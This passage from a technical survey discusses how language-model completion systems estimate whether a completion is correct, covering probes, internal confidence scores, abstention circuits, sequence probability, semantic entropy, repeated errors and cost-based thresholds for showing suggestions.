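P(Yes) = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1, P(Yes) is about 0.73. The model computes this in one pass, without generating any text. If it leans towards "yes" in general, the builder can raise the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9, but that won't help if the model gives its highest probabilities to questions it would get wrong.

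Training can improve the estimate. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes models trained to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", a model with 52 billion parameters gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%, although the model had not been trained to take source material into account.

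The model's estimate of whether it can answer rises when the prompt contains an answer. This is useful in a mail program, where the fact may be in an earlier message. It is risky in a data void, where few reliable pages exist, because a planted page would presumably raise the estimate as much as an accurate one. A system that adds retrieved pages to the prompt should therefore record the estimate before and after adding them. A large increase shows that the completion depends on those pages, and the system can check how reliable they are.

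### Classifiers that read the model's activations

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on the wording of the prompt. A probe avoids the prompt by reading the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. The probe is a small classifier, trained separately while the language model stays unchanged.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built an early probe of this kind, called KEEN. They gave a model the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They then took the activations at the last token of the name, from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model, and averaged them into a single list, z. The probe's score is:

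score = σ(θ · z)

The weights θ determine how much each number in the list counts, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Gottesman and Geva trained the weights to predict what share of questions about each subject the model would answer correctly. Their data covered 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each.

On subjects the probe had not seen, its scores correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. The popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. The activations therefore contain information about what a model has learned that page popularity does not capture. However, a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation in accuracy between subjects.

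Probes can also become outdated without any visible sign when a model is trained further. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 on more text about one subject, its accuracy on that subject and the probe's score rose together, but the model got worse at some other subjects. Among 85 subjects the researchers selected because the probe had missed the decline, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The information was still in the middle layers, where the probe reads, but the later layers no longer turned it into answers. Builders therefore need to test the probe again after updating the model.

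KEEN also rates whole subjects rather than individual facts. It might estimate that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon, but its estimate doesn't show whether the model can correctly name the military academy he attended. Kandpal and colleagues found that counting the training documents that mention a subject has the same weakness. Some text also has no named subject, as in Gottesman and Geva's example of a question about how exercise influences mental health.

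### Internal Confidence

A probe needs a set of labelled questions for each new model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes Internal Confidence, a method that needs no training. It starts from the yes-or-no question, but reads P(Yes) in many places inside the model instead of only at the end.

Normally, a model converts activations into token scores only at its last layer and last token. The same conversion also works on the activations of earlier layers and earlier tokens, so each combination of layer and token yields its own P(Yes). Internal Confidence is a weighted average of these readings:

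IC = Σₙ Σₗ w(n) · w(l) · P(Yes at token n, layer l)

The weights shrink with distance from a chosen centre:

w(d) = exp(−α·d²) / Σ exp(−α·d²)

Here d is the number of layers or tokens between a reading and the centre, and the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. Chen and colleagues put the centre at the last layer and last token and set α to 1. These settings give the last layer about 72% of the weight, the layer before it 27% and the one before that 1%, and tokens are weighted the same way. About 97% of the final score therefore comes from four readings, in the last two layers and at the last two tokens.

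Centring the method on the end of the model is convenient but not always best. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single reading at layer 27 separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than the reading at the very end. Finding the best centre takes labelled questions, which the method is meant to avoid. But the researchers used 100 labelled examples to find the informative layers for one set of questions about popular misconceptions, because those layers were so far from the end.

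The table gives the AUROC for each of three 2024 models, measuring how well the method separates questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The average row covers the first three question sets.

| | Phi (3.8 billion parameters) | Llama (8 billion) | Qwen (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.647 | 0.687 | 0.719 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.607 | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.539 | 0.657 | 0.668 |
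| Average | 0.598 | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Average for plain P(Yes) | 0.598 | 0.555 | 0.609 |
| SimpleQA (harder factual questions) | 0.612 | 0.556 | 0.560 |

The extra readings help the two larger models but make no difference, on average, to the smallest. This matters because suggestion systems that must respond between keystrokes tend to use small models. The Llama and Qwen scores on SimpleQA are also discouraging, since they are only a little better than guessing. SimpleQA's questions concern obscure facts, so they resemble weakly supported topics more closely than ordinary trivia does.

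Speed is the method's main advantage. On the mathematics problems, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question with Qwen-14B and reached an AUROC of 0.668. The best score that needs a finished answer, based on the probability of the whole answer, reached 0.685 but took 25.1 seconds. (Chen and colleagues call 0.668 the best result in this comparison, overlooking the 0.685.)

The method looks better on mathematics, however, because the answers are long. On TriviaQA, where an answer is a few words, scoring the finished answer in the same way took 2.5 seconds and reached 0.769, compared with 0.2 seconds and 0.719 for Internal Confidence. A typical completion is closer in length to a trivia answer than to a worked solution, so a suggestion system would save less time and lose more accuracy than it would on mathematics. Scores that use a draft have also improved. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal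 Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.86 on six question sets.

The scores aren't well calibrated either. For Qwen-14B on TriviaQA, Internal Confidence differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't give when they offer a model only over the internet. Their customers can still ask the yes-or-no question, and can read the probability of "yes" if the service returns it.

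### What an AUROC of 0.67 is worth

An AUROC of 0.67 means that, about two times in three, a question the model can answer scores higher than one it can't. This is a weak basis for deciding whether to show a completion.

Suppose a model would complete 600 of 1,000 prefixes correctly and 400 wrongly. If the system shows every completion, 40% of them will be wrong. Suppose also that the scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.67. A threshold that blocks half of the wrong completions would also block about 160 of the right ones, and 31% of the completions still shown would be wrong. A threshold that blocks 90% of the wrong completions would block about 450 of the right ones, and about 21% of the remaining 190 or so would still be wrong.

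A user would notice the missing completions long before noticing the improvement in accuracy, so a suggestion system should not withhold completions based on a score this weak alone. The score can still help with decisions where mistakes matter less. Chen and colleagues use it to choose when to search for documents and when to pass a question to a larger model. A mistaken low score then adds a short delay instead of removing a good completion. In their test with Phi and TriviaQA, they found a threshold that let the system skip some searches without losing accuracy.

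### Familiar names and the default refusal

These scores work partly because models process familiar and unfamiliar names differently. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

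Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. They appeared at the last token of a name and were clearest in the middle layers. The feature for unknown names responded to the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not to "12 Angry Men". It also responded to "Michael Joordan", so a typing error can cause a famous name to be treated as unknown. A suggestion system that uses such a feature should correct the spelling first.

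Ferrando and colleagues showed that these features affect what the model does. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest chat version of Gemma 2, the model declined to answer nearly all of their test questions, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented facts about "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in two larger models. In all three models, later parts of the model attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and the unknown-name feature reduces this attention.

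Research that Anthropic published in March 2025 on the internal workings of its Claude models points to a similar mechanism. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that "known entity" circuits can override the refusal. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a fictional person, but made things up when the researchers injected signals of familiarity.

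This mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact needed to complete the text. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes this happening with Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher whose name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal. A prefix like "Napoleon's first landlord was called" poses the same problem. Any check that depends mainly on recognising the name will let it through, and the completion may be a plausible French surname. A prefix about the mayor of a small village is easier to catch, because the village's name is unfamiliar.

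The opposite error also occurs. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research publication, reports that a feature for "I don't know" becomes more active when Claude plays a child, even though the model knows the answer. If a builder used such a feature to decide when to withhold completions, suggestions might disappear while a novelist is writing dialogue.

Recognising a name and predicting an error may also involve different features. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that predicted errors when the model answered. The best one, in an earlier Gemma chat model, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. That is better than most of the results for Internal Confidence, but the researchers excluded questions about basketball players because the model had declined to answer nearly all of them. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements like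 one saying that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

### Whether models act on their confidence

A model can contain a signal about what it knows without using it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They turned factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded how confident each model was in its choice. They then asked the same 1,000 questions again, adding abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of when it would abstain than the difficulty of the question.

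Researchers then changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B directly. They computed the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 7.0% of questions when they raised its confidence and 66.5% when they lowered it. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability between the abstention option and the real answers, which is good evidence that the model's confidence helps cause its abstention.

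The benefit to users was small, though. Accuracy on the answered questions was 53.7% when the model answered nearly everything and 59.2% when it answered only a third. These figures imply that abstaining more often removed about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions. The model acted on its confidence, which was a poor predictor of whether its answers were right.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied which parts of a model lead it to answer or abstain. At the last token of the input, before the model generates anything, they computed a margin:

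Δ = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know")

A positive margin means the model is set to answer. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. In those cases, the model had some indication that it should abstain but answered anyway.

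To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward layer, the two main kinds of component in a language model. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate toward fully open or fully closed. The gates on the components that mattered stayed between the two, and these components made up a median of 5.2% of the total.

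Components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the model than those that promote abstention, which are often too weak to reverse the earlier components' effect. Even on questions that the model correctly declines, the running total of these effects favours an answer until about 80% of the way through the layers. A trigger that reads an early layer to save time could therefore miss much of the later shift towards abstention.

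Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Nguyen and colleagues got better results when they left the model unchanged and trained a small network on the contributions of the important components. On held-out questions, the network reached an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin, and needless abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two question sets not used in training, its decisions were correct about seven percentage points more often than the margin's.

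Nguyen and colleagues' AUROC of 0.864 is not directly comparable with the 0.671 of Internal Confidence, because the tasks are different. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer, and questions whose accompanying documents lacked the necessary information. The wording or the documents can reveal that such a question is unanswerable, but the text "The mayor of" followed by a village's name doesn't reveal whether the model has learned the mayor's name. They state that they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which is the kind of error a suggestion system would make here.

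### Half-typed prefixes

Suppose somebody is typing "The fire chief of Harrold-Oklaunion is", about the small Texas community from Golebiewski and boyd's study of data voids. When they have typed only "The fire chief of", the topic has not appeared yet. The model has plenty of information about fire chiefs, so a check at this point could return a high score that has nothing to do with Harrold-Oklaunion. The system has to discard that score and check again once the name appears.

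The check may also raise false alarms when a name is only partly typed. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found appear at the last token of a name, and they are sensitive enough that "Joordan" registers as unfamiliar. "Michael Jor" might too, even though the user is about to type a very well-known name. Waiting for a space or punctuation mark would avoid some false alarms, but many names have several words, and finishing a half-typed name is one of the most useful things a suggestion system does. For that task, a list of known names that begin with the same letters is probably a better guide than the activations.

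Sometimes the topic first appears in the model's completion. After an ordinary prefix like "My grandmother grew up in", the model may name an obscure village and add a false detail about its church. No check on the prefix can reveal this in advance, so only a filter on the completion can catch it.

Two results suggest that a prefix can reveal whether a subject is familiar to the model before it can reveal whether a particular completion will be right. Gottesman and Geva could predict accuracy from a subject's name alone. In a control test by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B's activations explained up to 58% of the variation in its confidence just before it answered, but almost none, at any layer, at the last token of the question, before the four options. That doesn't rule out a check on the prefix, because the test measured confidence in one of the four options, which the model had not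 yet processed.

The input format matters too. Nguyen and colleagues' margin relies on the model having a realistic chance of beginning its reply with "I don't know". A model that continues the user's sentence would almost never do so, because people rarely write "The fire chief of Harrold-Oklaunion is I don't know". Ferrando and colleagues measured their error-predicting feature at a marker that opens the chatbot's turn, and a bare prefix has no such marker. A builder could wrap the prefix in an instruction, such as "Can you complete this sentence accurately?", but the model would then have to process the wrapped text as well as the prefix. A probe trained on ordinary prefixes would avoid this extra pass, because it reads activations that the model already computes for the completion.

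A more basic difficulty is that many prefixes have no single right completion. Chen and colleagues restricted their work to questions with definite answers and treated ambiguity as negligible. If a model is asked whether it can complete "See you on" accurately, it isn't clear what "yes" would mean, and a low score might reflect only that the writer could choose any day. The system would have to detect that a prefix calls for a fact before using the score to withhold a completion.

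An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could turn factual questions into statements, cut each statement after every word, as Mitra and Craswell cut search queries at every character, and have the model complete each prefix. They could then measure how well the score at each cut predicts whether the completion is true. They should report results separately for prefixes that end before the topic's name and prefixes that include it. Otherwise, a score that only detects whether a name has appeared could be mistaken for a measure of what the model knows.

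## Scoring a completion once it is drafted

Once a system has drafted a completion, a filter can score the specific claim in it, such as the name of a particular mayor. This takes longer than computing Chen and colleagues' Internal Confidence score, which needs only the prefix.

### Sequence probability

As a language model writes, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The sequence probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, each calculated from the prefix and the tokens before it:

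P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

This score falls as a completion gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a sequence probability of 0.36, and so do two tokens at 0.60 each, although the model was much surer of every word in the longer text. Builders therefore often average over the tokens, using logarithms:

length-normalised log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Converted back from logarithms, this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 for the long completion and 0.60 for the short one. (Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by the geometric mean.)

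*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls averaging the log-probability over tokens an ad-hoc solution. Averaging can also make the score worse. On three sets of mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that it lowered the AUROC of the log-probability, because a solution's length helped to predict errors. Inline suggestions vary much less in length than worked solutions, so averaging would probably do little harm in a mail program.

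### How Smart Compose used the score

Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a sentence in an email, is the best-documented early example. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that drafted several candidates on almost every keystroke and had to respond within 60 milliseconds for 90% of requests. It extended the candidates one likely token at a time, keeping only the best, until they reached the end of a sentence or a maximum length. It then ranked them by length-normalised log-probability and showed the top one if its score passed a threshold. Google called this threshold check "triggering", although it filtered text that had already been drafted. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) describes ranking followed by a fixed threshold as the general practice in autocomplete.

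Google set the threshold so that users would see suggestions at a target rate, which did not control how often the suggestions were wrong. In one test, 84.6% of the one-word suggestions that passed the threshold matched what the user had written, but only 31.8% of the five-word suggestions did. Part of the gap arises because the score is averaged over the words. If each word has a 0.85 chance of matching, a five-word suggestion has the same average score as a one-word suggestion, but only a 0.44 chance that all five words match. Keeping the error rate the same at every length would require a stricter threshold for longer suggestions.

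Smart Compose also avoided much of the problem of weakly supported topics because Google replaced personal names and infrequent words with special tokens before training. The main model therefore had little chance to learn, for example, a village mayor's name. It mostly suggested stock phrases such as "Look forward to seeing you", whereas a general language model will readily write a name.

### One doubtful name among ten tokens

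Suppose a model drafts ten tokens about a village, giving nine ordinary words a probability of 0.99 each and the mayor's name 0.20. The sequence probability is low, at 0.18, but the geometric mean is 0.84, which would pass many thresholds even though the model gave a low probability to the name, the one token that matters.

A low sequence probability isn't specific to that problem either. A draft with ten tokens at 0.844 each also scores 0.18, with the same geometric mean, but its uncertainty could come entirely from small choices of wording. The lowest token probability distinguishes the two drafts, since it is 0.20 in the first and 0.844 in the second. *Functional Entropy* (2026) includes this measure among its scores for generated code. The measure needs no extra model calls, and it identifies the weak word for interfaces that can mark it.

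Average token probability can also be misleading in code completion. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested thousands of line completions. Of those with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests. They used the ordinary mean, which would be 0.91 for the draft about the mayor. The average is therefore badly calibrated, though this result doesn't show how well it ranks completions. For Codex, an earlier code model, they found that token probabilities were well calibrated as predictions of the next token in the original code. A model can therefore be good at predicting what a programmer would write next even if its probabilities don't show whether the finished line works.

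The lowest-token score has the opposite weakness, because models often give names a low probability even when the names are correct. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place, and labelled 15% of the units false. They then scored each unit by the average negative log-probability of its tokens under Llama 3 8B. The AUROC was 0.57, and at the best cutoff only 18% of the flagged units were false, barely more than the 15% expected from flagging units at random. Scoring ChatGPT's writing may have been harder for Llama than scoring its own.

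A method called Focus reached 0.78 on the same units. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is in general, and raises the score of words that depend on earlier doubtful ones. It needs the model's attention weights, so it only suits builders who run the model themselves. Yeh and colleagues also found that errors were concentrated at the ends of sentences, with 36% of the last six words false, compared with 9% of the first six. This matters for inline suggestions because they usually supply the end of a sentence.

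### Why a weekday and a surname can score the same

The probability of the chosen token ignores how the model distributed the rest. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum is over every possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token, and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, five equally likely tokens give an entropy of log 5, or about 1.61.

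The entropy is therefore 1.61 both for the five working days after "See you on" and for five equally likely surnames after "The mayor of the village is". Like the probability of a single option, entropy can't be used to tell whether the writer could mean any of several things or the system lacks the relevant knowledge.

Waiting for another letter helps with the weekdays, but it can make a surname look better supported than it is. If the user types "W" after "The mayor of the village is", the probability of "Weber" may rise to 0.8 because it is a common surname that starts with W. The system has no more information about the village than before, and the mayor may be called Wagner.

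When a model has learned N equally good answers to a question, each gets a probability of only 1/N, so a right answer can look like a guess. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this effect with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set had one question with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one too vague to answer. The study rated 16 scoring methods on a scale where 0 is random ranking and 1 is perfect. Averaged across five models, all 16 did worse on questions with several acceptable answers than on those with one. The rating for sequence probability fell from 0.580 to 0.417, and the rating for average token entropy fell from 0.593 to 0.405.

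Vague questions caused the opposite error. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A prefix like "The mayor of Springfield is" could have the same effect, because the model may pick one of the many Springfields and give its mayor a high probability.

Entropy did little better on code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared passing and failing programs written by the model OpenCoder. The failing programs had only slightly higher average entropy, and the two groups' values overlapped heavily. Looking only at the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy didn't separate the groups either.

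### Agreement between repeated samples

A model with little information about who the mayor is may produce a different name each time it completes the sentence. A system can therefore sample several completions at random and check whether they agree. This also works when a service doesn't provide token probabilities, but each sample requires an extra model call.

A simple comparison of the wording treats "named Anna Weber" and "called Anna Weber" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the samples by meaning before calculating entropy. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, a second language model judges whether each of two samples implies the other, and if so, they go into the same group. The score is:

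H_sem = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k. Suppose five samples complete "The mayor of the village is" with "Anna Weber", "named Anna Weber", "called Anna Weber", "Karl Huber" and "Josef Braun". The first three have the same meaning, so the groups contain 60%, 20% and 20% of the samples, and the semantic entropy is 0.95. If the system treated every wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be 1.61.

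The grouping rule can separate completions that differ only in extra detail. "Anna Weber, who took office in 2019" implies "Anna Weber", but not the other way round, so the two go in different groups even though the name is the same. Longer completions can therefore look more uncertain because they contain more details. A system could avoid some of this by comparing only the names, dates and numbers.

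Five samples also give a coarse score. There are seven ways to divide five samples into groups by size, so this version of semantic entropy can take only seven values, and many right and wrong completions will get the same score. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that a small sample may miss plausible answers, and combines semantic entropy with token probabilities from all the samples to recover some of the lost information.

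### Asking the model about its own draft

A system can also put the draft back into the prompt, ask the model whether it is true, and read the probability of "True". The model then assesses a specific claim rather than whether it can answer a question. Spiess and colleagues also used a version that counts only the probabilities of "True" and "False", as P(Yes) does with "yes" and "no".

In tests on code, this kind of self-evaluation worked better in some settings than in others. GPT-3.5's skill score on line completions rose from 0 to 0.15 when the prompt also contained similar examples. A skill score of 0 means the stated probabilities are no better than always giving the average success rate, and 1 means they are perfect. The gain is real, but the system needs a collection of earlier completions that somebody has already tested, and a weakly supported topic is unlikely to have many close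 matches in it.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on the same generated answers. The AUROC column gives the range across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with each model's score averaged over the question-answering sets. The other columns come from efficiency tests on the smallest model, run on one data-centre GPU.

| Method | Extra model calls | Seconds per 100 answers | Final scoring step, per answer | AUROC |
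|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 0.06 ms | 0.67–0.76 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 173.9 | 0.20 ms | 0.68–0.77 |
| Agreement in wording | 5 | 435.3 | 5.6 ms | 0.60–0.71 |
| Agreement in meaning (SelfCheckGPT) | 5 | 441.1 | 51 ms | 0.63–0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 443.8 | 74 ms | 0.59–0.66 |

The sampling methods used almost a hundred times as much computation as perplexity and did no better on average. Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score using the test set, so a score that ranked answers backwards still received credit, which may have made the weaker methods look better than they are. But semantic entropy slightly outperformed sequence probability on the single-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, by 0.589 to 0.580. Semantic entropy may have scored low partly because of the small number of samples and the range of question formats. Neither study gives a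 builder much reason to generate five extra drafts.

Self-evaluation did best with the two Qwen models, but perplexity did better with the two Llama models. Model size may also matter. On trivia questions, perplexity beat self-evaluation by 0.831 to 0.762 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, while self-evaluation won by 0.858 to 0.788 with a 70-billion-parameter one. A system that must respond between keystrokes is more likely to use the smaller model.

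Token probabilities and entropy easily fit a limit like Smart Compose's 60 milliseconds, because the model produces them while drafting. On this evidence, sampling doesn't fit. Ten-token completions would take much less than the 4.4 seconds per answer in the table, because the samples in the cost test averaged about 45 tokens, and a system with enough hardware could generate all five samples at once. But semantic entropy took another 74 milliseconds to group and score the samples, which exceeds the limit even without the time to generate them. Comparing the samples' wording took only 5.6 milliseconds, so it is the more realistic choice for a system that can generate the samples in time.

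It is less clear whether self-evaluation is fast enough to run during typing. Li and colleagues let the model write 68 tokens on average when judging its answer, but reading the probability of "True" takes only one pass. In the same tests, a weaker method that asked the model to state its confidence as a number took about three tokens and 0.11 seconds per answer. A one-token check on faster hardware might therefore be fast enough, particularly if the system reuses its earlier computation on the prefix. Otherwise, these slower checks suit a pause in typing or a longer draft that the user has requested.

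### Errors that the model repeats

All these scores depend on the model being less certain when it is wrong. But if Anna Weber's name often appears with the village's name in the training text because she runs the school, the model may give her name a probability of 0.95, repeat it in every sample, and rate its own draft as true, so that every score is high even though the completion is wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well several methods find such errors. They gave each model a question, took its most likely answer, and drew 15 more at random. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested how well each method separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and right answers from errors that varied between samples. These are the AUROCs on trivia questions:

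| Method | Llama 8B, varying errors | Llama 8B, self-consistent errors | Qwen 7B, varying errors | Qwen 7B, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.846 | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.536 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.802 | 0.684 | 0.837 | 0.748 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.923 | 0.522 | 0.912 | 0.445 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If all the samples have the same meaning, they form one group and the entropy is zero, which is the best possible score. The declines in the other two rows are more informative, because a repeated error doesn't by definition have a high token probability or pass self-evaluation. Self-evaluation declined the least of the three. Classifiers trained on the models' activations did better than all three on these errors but also lost accuracy, so the problem isn't limited to the text the model produces.

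According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. Larger models don't necessarily make these repeated errors less common. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, and so made up a growing share of the mistakes. Those models date from 2024, but in September 2026 *From Tokens to Semantics* still described consistently confident errors as difficult to identify, even with its combined scores.

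A second model can help, because different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, and trained a classifier on the second model's activations. They combined this with a classifier on the first model to detect Qwen 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. The AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama 70B as the second model, and to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The second model only has to read the draft, so a small one might be fast enough for inline suggestions.

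Two models trained on much of the same web text may still both repeat a popular myth or wrongly link Anna Weber to the mayor's office. To catch the error about Weber, the system would have to find a page that names the mayor, such as one on the municipality's website, and compare the draft with it.

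## Setting the threshold for showing a completion

A system that scores its completions needs a cutoff below which it shows nothing. Google set Smart Compose's cutoff to reach a target display rate. A builder can instead calculate the cutoff from the time a completion saves and the time it takes up.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an accepted completion saves the user b seconds, and a rejected one costs c seconds of attention. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the completion saves this much time on average:

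p × b − (1 − p) × c

Showing a completion saves time on average when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is greater than c/(b + c), where b is the time an accepted completion saves and c is the time a rejected one wastes. If b is 4 seconds and c is 1 second, the threshold is 0.20. A completion with a 0.30 chance of acceptance then saves half a second on average, and one with a 0.10 chance wastes half a second.

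This reasoning predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) discusses when software should act on its own, using the example of LookOut, a program for scheduling meetings. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give the calculation: estimate the probability that the user has a certain goal, work out the expected utility of acting and of not acting, and choose the option with the higher expected utility.

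Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a version for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code:

threshold = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

If a programmer needs 1 second to check a suggestion, 6 seconds to write the code after rejecting it and 1 second to edit the suggestion after accepting it, the threshold is 1/(6 − 1), again 0.20. A half-second delay before the suggestion appears raises the threshold to 0.30, but only if the programmer stops working to wait for it.

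The formula's inputs are hard to measure. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict checking time from the code and the suggestion, their best model explained only 13% of the variation, so they built a filter that relies on the chance of acceptance alone. That chance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In data from 21 programmers, a model given only the recorded activity predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for a model also given what the programmer was doing, such as thinking or reading documentation.

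Checking time is also easy to underestimate, because people often check a suggestion after accepting it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that programmers who examined a suggestion before accepting it spent an average of 3.96 seconds on it, or 7.03 seconds including later checks. When they accepted first and thought about it afterwards, the average was 15.2 seconds and the median 6.5. A builder who measures only the time before acceptance will overestimate b and set the threshold too low.

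### Accepted completions that are wrong

The simple rule counts every accepted completion as a success. If a user accepts "Anna Weber" as the mayor's name when the mayor is Karl Huber, the rule still records four seconds saved.

Let a be the probability of acceptance, e the probability that an accepted completion is wrong, and h the extra cost of each such error in seconds. The system should show the completion when this is positive:

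a(b − eh) − (1 − a)c

Suppose b is 4 seconds, c is 1 second, and correcting an error later takes 60 seconds. If half of users accept the completion, the break-even error probability is 5%. The table gives the average time saved per completion shown, both for this case and for a completion that nearly all users accept.

| Error probability among accepted | 50% accept | 95% accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
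| 5% | 0 | 0.9 seconds |
| 10% | −1.5 seconds | −2.0 seconds |

At an error probability of 10%, each acceptance loses two seconds on average, so a higher acceptance rate makes the result worse. Whatever the acceptance rate, showing a completion is justified only if its error probability is below b/h, which is 6.7% here.

This matters most on weakly supported topics. Someone who lives in the village will reject the wrong name for its mayor, but a stranger has no reason to doubt a plausible one. The same completion therefore has a higher a and a higher e for the stranger, and a filter that predicts only acceptance would be more likely to show it to the stranger.

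The 60 seconds is an assumption. If a wrong name in an invitation takes ten minutes to correct, the break-even error probability at 50% acceptance falls to 0.5%. The recipient may spend some of those ten minutes, and the suggestion system's logs won't include that time.

A system can also show most of a completion and leave a gap for the doubtful word. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for code that leaves a gap when the probability of the model's most likely token is below 1 − (effort of filling a gap / effort of correcting a wrong token). If filling takes 2 seconds and correcting takes 5, the cutoff is 0.60.

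Zhu and colleagues also give a version of the cutoff based on entropy, but it assumes that all plausible tokens are about equally likely and can be wrong when they are not. If one token has a probability of 0.90 and a thousand others share the rest, the entropy is about 1.02, twice the entropy cutoff of 0.51 for these costs, yet the best token is well worth showing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities are uneven and that costs change with the code around the cursor, so they trained models to decide when to leave a gap instead of using a fixed cutoff.

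### Turning scores into probabilities

The break-even rules need real probabilities, and a raw score rarely is one, as Spiess and colleagues' tests on code completions showed.

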